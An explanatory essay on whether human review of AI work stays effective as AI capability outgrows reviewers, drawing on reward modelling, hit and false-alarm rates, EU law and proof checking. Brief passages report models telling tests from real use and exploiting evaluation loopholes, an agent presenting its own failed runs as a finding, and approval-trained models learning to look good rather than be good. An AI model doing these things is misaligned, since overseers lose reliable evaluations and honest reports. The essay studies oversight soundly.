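# Human oversight of AI as the capability gap widens, and cognitive enhancement as a remedy

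## What human overseers of AI are asked to do

Human oversight of AI means that people review what an AI system produces or does and can accept, correct or stop it. Developers rely on it when they train a system and decide whether to release it, and businesses rely on it when they use the system in their daily work. Software does much of the checking, but Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", meaning that a person has decided what counts as acceptable.

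A software engineer at a payments company might ask an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, to rewrite the code that issues refunds. An hour later, the agent returns a 4,000-line change across sixty files, with a summary and a set of passing tests. The company requires a person to approve any change before it reaches customers, so the engineer is the overseer. Her job is verification, which means finding out whether the work is correct rather than writing the code.

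Suppose the new code pays a refund twice whenever a customer presses the button twice within a second, and the agent's tests don't cover this case. If the engineer stops changes with faults like that more often than she stops sound ones, her oversight is effective. If she skims the summary, sees that the tests passed and would approve the change whether or not it had a fault, her oversight is nominal, meaning that bad work gets through about as often as good work. An observer can't tell from a single approval which kind of oversight she is providing.

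Agents of this kind are ordinary products by late 2026. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software among the model's uses. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer work, at roughly 40 minutes per task, so reviewers still have many errors to catch. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to check each 40-minute task can keep up with four such agents running continuously. A company can start a fifth agent faster than it can find another reviewer.

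### Where people judge AI

The engineer's judgement is one of several that matter. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find that shaping a model's behaviour involves human judgement at every stage: people curate the training data, express preferences among outputs, audit the system and oversee it while it works.

Preferences do their work during training, most often through a method with the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater marks the better one. From many such comparisons the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns a number to any answer. They tune it until its numbers reproduce the raters' choices. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the usual formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

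1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. The developers then have the language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater looks at the new answers. Through the reward model, the raters' earlier choices shape the language model's replies to requests that no rater saw.

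The same formula shows which rating errors do the damage. If hurried raters pick the better answer only 60% of the time, the reward model will give that answer a lead of about 0.4 points, a weak signal in the right direction. But if 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one on some kind of question, the wrong answer gets the same lead. Training then pushes the model towards confident error, and collecting more ratings of the same sort only reinforces the mistake. Shi and colleagues describe the result as supervision that rewards behaviour which "looks good" without being good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which deals with handing AI safety research over to AI agents, makes a stronger claim about research tasks that lack a crisp standard of success and are difficult to supervise. It argues that human approval does not indicate correctness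 at all on these tasks, and that training directly on that approval will not suffice.

Some other training methods skip the separate reward model but still use comparisons that people make between answers. Others have an AI rate answers against principles that people write.

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities and publish the results in a system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews an OpenAI system card whose headings include biological threats, cyber threats, AI self-improvement and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Automated attackers do part of this testing, but people choose the tests and decide whether the results justify a release. They base that decision on a sample of behaviour that may not be representative. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety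 Report*, write that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. Even an examiner who reads every result carefully could therefore miss a dangerous ability.

An agent may stop and ask before a step that is hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money. OpenAI normally gives users of its agents two protections beyond the model's own training, called "auto-review" and "confirmation policy". How well people judge such steps depends on the conditions. Shi and colleagues paid raters to assess, among other things, plans for AI agents to carry out. Panels of three raters working without AI help judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, with the most common answer counting as the verdict. That rate is respectable, but it still lets through about one unsafe plan in ten, and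 the raters had no other task, while the engineer with the refund code works alone and has other work waiting.

After an AI system is released, monitoring covers the actions that nobody approved in advance. Software scans records of what the system did and passes suspicious cases to people, who can investigate, restrict the system or withdraw it. These people see a small fraction of the system's activity, usually after it has happened.

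A wrong judgment does much more harm in some of these jobs than in others. An overseer who carelessly approves a bad action lets through only that action, but an error that raters make consistently affects every copy of the model.

### The capability gap

All of these jobs become harder if the AI becomes more capable than the people who do them. The capability gap is the difference between how well an AI system and its overseer can do the same task. It depends on the system, the person and the task, so there is no general answer to how far ahead AI is.

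AI is very far ahead of almost everyone in mathematics. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of problems that can occupy specialists for hours or days. A gap of that size does less harm to oversight in mathematics than it would elsewhere, because an AI system can write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Readers who could never have found the proof themselves therefore don't need to trust the system that did. Such checkers are seldom available for refund code and never for research plans.

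People still have better judgement than AI models in some ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts. They also preferred their own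 output to better work by people, which is the most telling result for human oversight because it concerns judging work and not just producing it.

Hong's November results followed a first round in October, when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score as the share of items met on a list of what Epoch would expect from an employee. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. The top models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a colleague had submitted it.

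One of the failures shows what an overseer is for. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra capped their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. An overseer has to ask why so many runs came back empty, as an experienced researcher would.

This comparison is limited because it covers a handful of tasks at one organisation, and the graders applied their own house standards. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, so the suite leans towards work on which people still lead. The results show that such work exists, but they are weak evidence of how much of it there is.

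Other evidence suggests that human experts are still well ahead of AI on some work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's performance gains. But such a lead can shrink quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a benchmark of freelance projects, in which human evaluators compare an AI's work with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared, and on 15.8% by July 2026.

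Bengio and colleagues call this uneven profile "jagged". Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Fable 5.2 is close to expert level in most intellectual work done at a computer but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that the weak spots are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. This presumably also makes them harder to look for.

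The unevenness persists within a single kind of task. On the 3,957 questions that Shi and colleagues assembled, panels of three people scored almost as well as Claude Sonnet (62.5% versus 65.3%). Yet only the panels were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model was right on 15.5%. An overseer who always knew whose answer to trust would have scored 78.0%, but knowing whose to trust is most of the difficulty.

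### Two claims about the gap

To prepare for tasks on which AI is ahead of its human overseers, researchers have been working on scalable oversight, which means methods that let weaker judges reliably supervise stronger systems. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the problem as how to supply dependable training signals when even human experts cannot reliably label the answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which prefers the term amplified oversight, gives the example of a person judging a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players with some moves that experts first took for blunders. The aim is for the person to reach a verdict as good as the one they would reach if they understood all the reasons behind the move and had unlimited time to reflect. The main idea is to get those reasons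 from AI. For instance, two copies of the model each point out flaws in the other's output, and the human judge decides after seeing both sets of criticisms. The verdict can then serve as a training signal, as ordinary ratings do.

Some people do not expect such methods to be enough, and their doubt rests on two separate claims. The first is that human oversight becomes nominal as the capability gap grows. People would still approve, grade and veto work, but their verdicts would depend less and less on its quality, partly because they could no longer judge it and partly because people tend to over-rely on machines that are usually right. The second is that making the overseers more intelligent would fix this. The first claim could be true and the second false, for example if the available gains in intelligence are too small or come too late.

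The case for cognitive enhancement also assumes that a lack of intelligence is what holds overseers back. Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision, and this assumption fits some better than others. Limited expertise restricts what people can verify, and people are poor at counterfactual reasoning, or working out what would have happened had things gone differently. A more intelligent overseer might do better at both. Intelligence would help less with limited attention and throughput, since a brilliant reviewer still reads one change at a time. People's judgements are also biased and sensitive to the context in which someone asks for them, and it is unclear whether greater intelligence would correct this. Finally, people hold plural and contested values, and it is hard to see how raising anyone's intelligence would settle which of those values a model should follow.

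Proposals to "augment" overseers can mean giving them external aids or enhancing their cognition. An external aid is a tool, procedure or AI assistant that helps a judge without changing the judge's brain or genome. Cognitive enhancement raises a person's own mental abilities through drugs, devices or genetic changes. When Shi and colleagues write about augmenting human capabilities, they mean external aids. Some of their raters chose among candidate answers that an AI had drafted, and others worked through a question that an AI had split into parts. If the payments company gives its engineer a second AI to search the refund code for faults, that is also an external aid. She can start using it the same day and stop the next, but she now has to decide whether to believe the output of two systems. A drug that sharpened her reasoning would not add a second system to check, but it would act on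 her body. If the enhancement were a genetic change to embryos, the people who benefited would not be old enough to review code for about twenty years.

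## When an approval is a real check and when it is a formality

An engineer's approval of refund code is a real check against double payments if she would have rejected the code had it contained that fault. The effort she puts into the review matters only if it would change her decision. She could read all 4,000 lines and still fail this counterfactual test, because the fault lies in the timing of two button presses and she is looking for arithmetic mistakes. A colleague who reads none of the code but tries pressing the refund button twice provides a real check against this fault, though not necessarily against others.

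An investigator can tell whether a reviewer's approval is a real check or a formality only by looking at many pieces of work, some faulty and some sound. After learning which were faulty, the investigator can compare how often the reviewer rejected each kind.

### Two rates instead of one

This comparison can be described with two terms from signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that she rejects. Her review is effective to the extent that the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. If the two rates are equal, the quality of the outputs made no difference to how often she rejected them.

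A manager can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer is checking the work. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. A careful reviewer rejects 16 of the faulty outputs and 4 sound ones. Another reviewer rejects 20 outputs at random without looking at any. Both approve 98% of the work, but the careful reviewer catches 80% of the faults, while the random reviewer catches 2% on average and, about two times in three, catches none. The outputs that the random reviewer approves are as likely to be faulty as unreviewed ones.

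The hit rate is no better as evidence if it stands alone. Anyone can catch 80% of the faults by rejecting 80% of everything:

| Reviewer | Faulty outputs rejected (of 20) | Sound outputs rejected (of 980) | Approval rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 | 4 | 98% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Random, rejects 20 | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Random, rejects 800 | 16 on average | 784 on average | 20% | 80% | 80% |
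| Careful but stricter | 19 | 32 | 94.9% | 95% | 3.3% |

The last row shows why the theory separates the ability to discriminate from the readiness to reject. In its standard model, every output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of sound work form one bell curve and impressions of faulty work form another, further along the scale. The reviewer rejects whatever exceeds some threshold. Her ability to discriminate is the distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

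d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the careful reviewer d′ is about 3.5, and for both random reviewers it is zero. The stricter reviewer also has a d′ of about 3.5. She sees no more than the careful reviewer does, but she has lowered her threshold, so she catches three more faults and sends back 28 more pieces of sound work. That trade is worth making if a missed fault costs more than about nine needless rejections. Telling reviewers to be tougher can therefore be good advice, but it moves them along the same curve. If d′ is zero, toughness only wastes sound work.

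The two rates are harder to measure than to define, because somebody has to find out which outputs were faulty, including those the reviewer missed. Real faults may also be too rare for a firm estimate. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the true hit rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. The obvious remedy is to plant faults. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies instruct a model to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors in a sealed-off copy of their systems, and count how much of it their oversight catches. They admit that the sealed-off setting makes the exercise less realistic. It also measures only the hit rate, so a company would need to publish its false alarms as well. A second proposal is to trace defects in real AI-written work and compare the defect rate under different levels of review. This comes closer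 to what matters, but Chan and colleagues rank it among the most laborious of their oversight measures.

### Deference, deterrence and blame

Some approvals fail the counterfactual test without being careless. A reviewer may have good reason to think the system judges better than she does. Suppose the system makes one faulty change in 10,000, and she catches faulty changes and rejects sound ones at the same rates as the careful reviewer. She would send back about 50 sound changes for every faulty one she caught, and her company might sensibly tell her to stop sending changes back. Her approvals would then be a formality, though one based on a justified belief about the system, and it would be a mistake to keep counting them as a safeguard.

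Deferring to an AI system is justified, rather than rubber-stamping, if the reviewer would have trusted the system less had it been worse. A mathematician who accepts a proof because the Lean checker accepted it has the best kind of grounds, since the checker would have rejected a wrong proof and she would then have rejected it too. A good record on independent tests is weaker grounds, because it supports trust in the system but doesn't show whether a particular piece of work is right. It is weaker still if models can distinguish tests from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report* warns. A reviewer who adopts an AI agent's view merely because the agent argued it fluently has no such grounds, though her approvals look the same as justified ones.

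Occasional audits work mainly by deterrence. An auditor who examines one output in twenty can't catch more than 5% of the faults, but there may be far fewer faults to catch because the people or systems producing the work expect audits. If she catches 80% of the faults in what she examines, someone who cuts a corner runs a 4% risk of discovery, so the penalty has to exceed 25 times the gain to deter them. If she catches only 2%, it has to exceed 1,000 times the gain. Deterrence therefore still depends on the auditor's ability to tell faulty work from sound work, though she has to use it less often. It has no effect on honest mistakes, because whoever makes them doesn't know it, and it is an open question how far an AI system responds to the prospect of a penalty, if at all.

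Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use a definition broad enough to include such audits. They judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely or less severe, and they distinguish three levels of ambition. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, the person detects and overrides errors. At the highest, which they call synergy, the person intervenes on bad outputs and leaves good ones alone so reliably that person and machine together outperform either alone. The counterfactual test corresponds most closely to error detection. A reviewer can pass it and still fall short of synergy if her false alarms do more harm than her correct interventions prevent.

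Some review survives mainly because it provides someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her version, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show, but her job was to watch a machine that rarely required intervention, and few people can do that well for long. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin sees the same problem in child welfare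 offices, where social workers take the blame for overriding the algorithm if a tragedy follows and for obeying it if it discriminates.

A reviewer may be good at catching faults whether or not the company holds her responsible for them, and fear of blame may even make her more careful. The crumple zone is a problem when she is held responsible for harm she lacks the means to prevent. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of control.

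### Hard cases for the test

A reviewer who has never rejected anything may be excellent. If all 1,000 outputs were sound, she was right to approve them all, and her hit rate is undefined because there were no faulty outputs to catch. The counterfactual test still gives the right verdict, since it depends on what she would do with faulty work, but her record contains no evidence of that. A regular trickle of rejections wouldn't prove that she was careful either. Her employer would have to plant faults to find out.

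Which faults the test covers also matters. The refund engineer may catch every arithmetic error but no timing errors, so her approval is a real check only on arithmetic. If timing errors are the expensive ones, an average over both kinds would overstate how effective her oversight is. For the same reason, a tool that lets her catch many more small faults may do little for safety.

A reviewer can provide a check by relying on a cue, but only while the cue still predicts faults. Suppose long changes contain most of the faults, and she rejects anything over 3,000 lines without reading it. Her hit rate exceeds her false-alarm rate, but a system that learned to split its work into short changes would get the same faults past her. Any claim that review is effective therefore has to specify the conditions it holds under, and for AI those should include reviewing a system that was rewarded in training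 for getting approval.

Finally, some faults are ones no reviewer could see. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool because it finds tumours from patterns in the pixels that are invisible to a doctor. If the doctor is asked to verify such a finding by eye, her d′ for that kind of finding stays near zero however long she looks. A biopsy could still settle whether the finding is correct.

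### Authority, control and the oversight gap

A reviewer can fail the test because she lacks knowledge or because she lacks power. If she spots every fault but her manager ships the rejected work anyway, her verdict has no effect. The engineer at the payments company more likely has the right to refuse the change but doesn't know enough to judge whether she should.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project and an agent may propose one. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing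 blindly might land her with a disastrous project. The agent thus decides in practice with probability

(1 − E) × e.

If the principal is informed 20% of the time and the agent 90%, the agent decides in 72% of cases and the principal in 20%. In the remaining 8% neither knows enough to choose. The principal hasn't signed away any rights, and an organisation chart would show her in charge throughout. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency shift real authority to the agent, and both are familiar to people who review AI agents. (A reviewer's incentives to become informed matter as well.)

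In their model, the uninformed principal is right to approve because of an assumption that the agent's favourite project is, on average, worth something to her. Making this assumption about AI is close to assuming what the oversight was supposed to establish. If the agent's favoured action could be much worse than doing nothing, uninformed approval is no longer a sensible default.

In the debate over autonomous weapons, many people demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that one can trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing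 or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires an approval step. A refund system that pays each customer once, and would behave differently if the company had good reason to change the policy, might satisfy tracking without anyone monitoring it. Clicking "approve" under time pressure does not by itself satisfy either condition. Tracking resembles the counterfactual test, but applies to the whole system rather than to one person's verdict. Tracing also covers understanding and responsibility, which hit rates don't measure. A reviewer could catch 80% of the faults without anyone having understood or accepted responsibility for the remaining 20%. The account is harder to apply than a pair of rates because people must first agree on which reasons are relevant and whose they are.

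You can't tell from a hit rate how much checking is enough. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They write about research and development at AI companies, but the definition also applies to other work. They distinguish both amounts from capacity, which covers the expertise to understand the work and the staff and tools to control it. Capacity can go unused, for instance when a company decides that review costs too much.

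Suppose the payments engineer needs ten minutes to review a change and would catch 80% of the faults. She can review 48 changes in an eight-hour day. If the agents produce 96 and she approves the rest unread, she catches only 40% of the faults, though her ability hasn't changed. Chan and colleagues expect automation to have some effects that widen the gap and others that narrow it. Automated researchers could produce more work to review per hour and raise the stakes of each decision, while companies employ fewer people with hands-on knowledge of the code. But AI agents leave extensive logs and can be monitored constantly in ways human employees would not accept, and a more capable system may make fewer errors. Chan and colleagues do not predict which effects will be larger, and they track changes in the need for oversight without trying to determine its proper level.

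### What European law requires

Two European laws turn these distinctions into obligations. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

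When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, no one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of false matches would together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but the second reviewer adds very little if both defer to the same high confidence score on the screen.

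None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. High-risk systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

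Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise, but in the first two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

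The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to escape it by having an employee sign off each automated refusal of a loan. On paper, regulators' guidance rules out such a "token gesture". According to the World Economic Forum's summary in *The oversight paradox*, the reviewer must be allowed to reverse the decision and must know enough to take everything relevant into account. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This comes close to the counterfactual test, because a lender that follows the score regardless of what else is in the file has left the decision to the agency.

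The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR that may change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states settled their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that they had yet to negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the amendments were not yet law.

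### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that rules of this kind protect anyone. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 oversight policies. Some restrict decisions made wholly by machine, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion, or require that the human contribution be meaningful. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that policies based on the assumption that they can make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official if something goes wrong. On this view, a nominal check is worse than none, because without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm itself.

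Green proposes putting the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if it was approved.

Defenders of the rules can reply that Article 14 requires much more than a human presence. It places duties on the people who build the system and identifies automation bias as a danger. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily and is sometimes impossible for people, but they treat failure largely as a design problem. An overseer with enough time, a usable interface, relevant training and clear responsibilities may succeed where one without them fails. If they are right, Green's evidence counts against badly designed oversight more than against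 oversight in general.

Besides catching the machine's errors, human review can bring in information the machine never had. An applicant whom a bank has refused can tell an employee that the debt on file belongs to someone else with the same name, and the employee needn't outperform the algorithm to act on that. This works well for appeals by individuals, but it offers little help with an AI agent's code or research, where nobody is likely to complain until the damage is done.

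A third reply is that without the rules, agencies might automate the same decisions with no reviewer at all. That would be a strong objection to simply repealing the rules, but Green proposes keeping human oversight wherever there is evidence that it works. The dispute is mostly about who must produce that evidence, and when. Htin would assign much of the burden through negligence law, making a company liable for putting a person in the loop without designing the work around what people can do. The World Economic Forum article proposes that the rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

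Green's objection applies to a specific gap in Article 14, which requires that people be enabled to oversee a system effectively but doesn't require anyone to measure whether they do. A company could supply the training, the interface and the stop button, and still employ reviewers who catch 2% of the faults. The Act calls for guidelines on applying its high-risk requirements, including Article 14, but the European Commission has yet to settle much of the detail. The guidelines could recommend that companies plant known faults and report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which would supply some of the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt a system.

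## Why a weaker judge struggles to tell good work from bad

A reviewer can have all the time, training and authority that Article 14 calls for and still not know enough to tell good work from bad. People who expect human oversight to become nominal think most overseers will end up in this position as AI improves. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On some important work, judging a result takes nearly as much skill as producing it.
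2. AI systems are becoming more skilled than people at that work.
3. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which rewards work that looks good to the judge.
4. So human approval comes to carry less information about quality.

A judge's approval is informative to the extent that it should change your estimate of the work's quality. Suppose half of an AI system's outputs are good, and a judge approves 90% of the good ones. If she approves only 20% of the bad ones, an output she approves has an 82% chance of being good. That chance falls to 60% if she approves 60% of the bad ones, and to 50% if she approves 90% of them, which is the same as before she judged the output.

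A widening gap in skill could cause this decline by itself. Training on approval could also cause it while the gap is still small, because such training removes the faults that the judge notices and leaves the ones she misses.

### Work that is hard to produce and easy to check

A lot of work takes far less skill to judge than to produce. An extreme example came in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry. He had found it with the company's Fable model. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts that he announced it in a casual message on X.

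The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, you can undo the map in the neighbourhood of any point. The conjecture was that you can then undo it everywhere. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out a map for which this fails. With u = 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to

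(u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The only other step is a short calculation to confirm that the determinant equals −2 everywhere.

Finding the map was much harder. A typical polynomial of this size has 120 coefficients to choose, and for the determinant to be constant, 1,329 other coefficients must cancel out. Tao concludes that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed. Yet Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the day of the announcement.

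Checking the map also didn't require understanding it. Tao wrote a long post to reduce the number of apparent miracles in the construction, but there was still one step he could confirm by calculation but not explain geometrically to his satisfaction.

Judging and producing are separate skills here because there are so many candidates and each takes so little work to test. When there are few candidates, a good judge is also a good producer, because she can test them all. A chess player who could judge every position perfectly would also play perfectly, since she could try each of the thirty or so legal moves and pick the best. She couldn't do the same with polynomials because there are too many to try.

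A counterexample is especially convenient to check because one case settles the matter. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a different kind of result, on matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations. Researchers had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected the true limit to be 2. OpenAI's system proved that the limit is exactly 9/4. Part of that claim is that no method can do better, including methods nobody has thought of, so no number of examples could confirm it.

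The proof fills a 111-page paper. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how readers can avoid relying on their own understanding of it. OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, along with a short file that states what the proof has to establish. A person reads the short file, and a computer checks the rest. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how Go Check Yourself, a site that audits machine-made proofs, rebuilt 592 modules of OpenAI's Lean code and ran them through two separate checking programs.

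### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether the statement means what people think it means. In the matrix case, the short file allows addition, subtraction and multiplication but leaves out division, which the paper's main theorem includes. Maier considers the difference small because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. Noticing the omission and judging its importance take some expertise, though far less than inventing the proof did.

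The refund engineer could face a worse version of this. Suppose an AI agent proves that its code never pays the same request twice. If pressing the button twice creates two requests, the customer will still get two refunds even though the proof is correct.

A formal check may also cover only part of a paper. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers by an internal model on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one such sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The proof does not cover the claim that there are infinitely many, and the lead paper uses a different method. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed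 smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) treats the wording of the formal statement as a separate question from running the checker.

Kim Morrison helped to develop the theory behind the lead paper's method, and few people are better placed to judge it. But in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) regrets that this route has no Lean proof yet, adding half-jokingly, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison responded by starting a project to write the missing proof and inviting readers to use their own AI systems to work on it.

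Other experts are willing to trust the producer. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he now presumes any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, because the companies have repeatedly backed up their claims with Lean. He adds that understanding the solutions may take years. His trust has good grounds, but it is safer for proofs that Lean has checked. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers in October after a sign error was found, and none of the three had a formal proof.

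### Work with no short check

A person who can't cook can tell that a soup tastes good, but not that its mushrooms will damage her liver next week. Much of what people want from AI is similar. Some of its quality is obvious to anyone, but the rest depends on things the judge can't observe in time.

Long code changes fall somewhere between a proof and a business strategy. If a colleague tells the refund engineer that the new code pays twice, he can press the button twice in front of her and show her the two refunds. He can't give her an equally short demonstration that 4,000 lines across sixty files contain no fault of any kind. Passing tests help, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to test. She may therefore be able to make well-founded rejections long after she has lost the ability to give well-founded approvals. (This is also why researchers hope that AI critics, which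 point out specific faults, can help human judges.)

A judge has less evidence for assessing strategic advice. A company that asks an AI system whether to enter a new market gets one recommendation. It sees the result years later, after luck and competitors' decisions have also affected it, and never learns what would have happened had it decided differently. To judge the recommendation beforehand, a manager has to predict its consequences, which takes the same skill the system needed to make it.

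Research plans have a similar problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI agents doing safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments even if none of them intended sabotage, and that they would probably leave more undetected systematic errors than human researchers would. Overseers could divide the research into smaller tasks that they can judge, but they would still have to combine the answers, and the paper finds that existing methods do this badly when the evidence is related.

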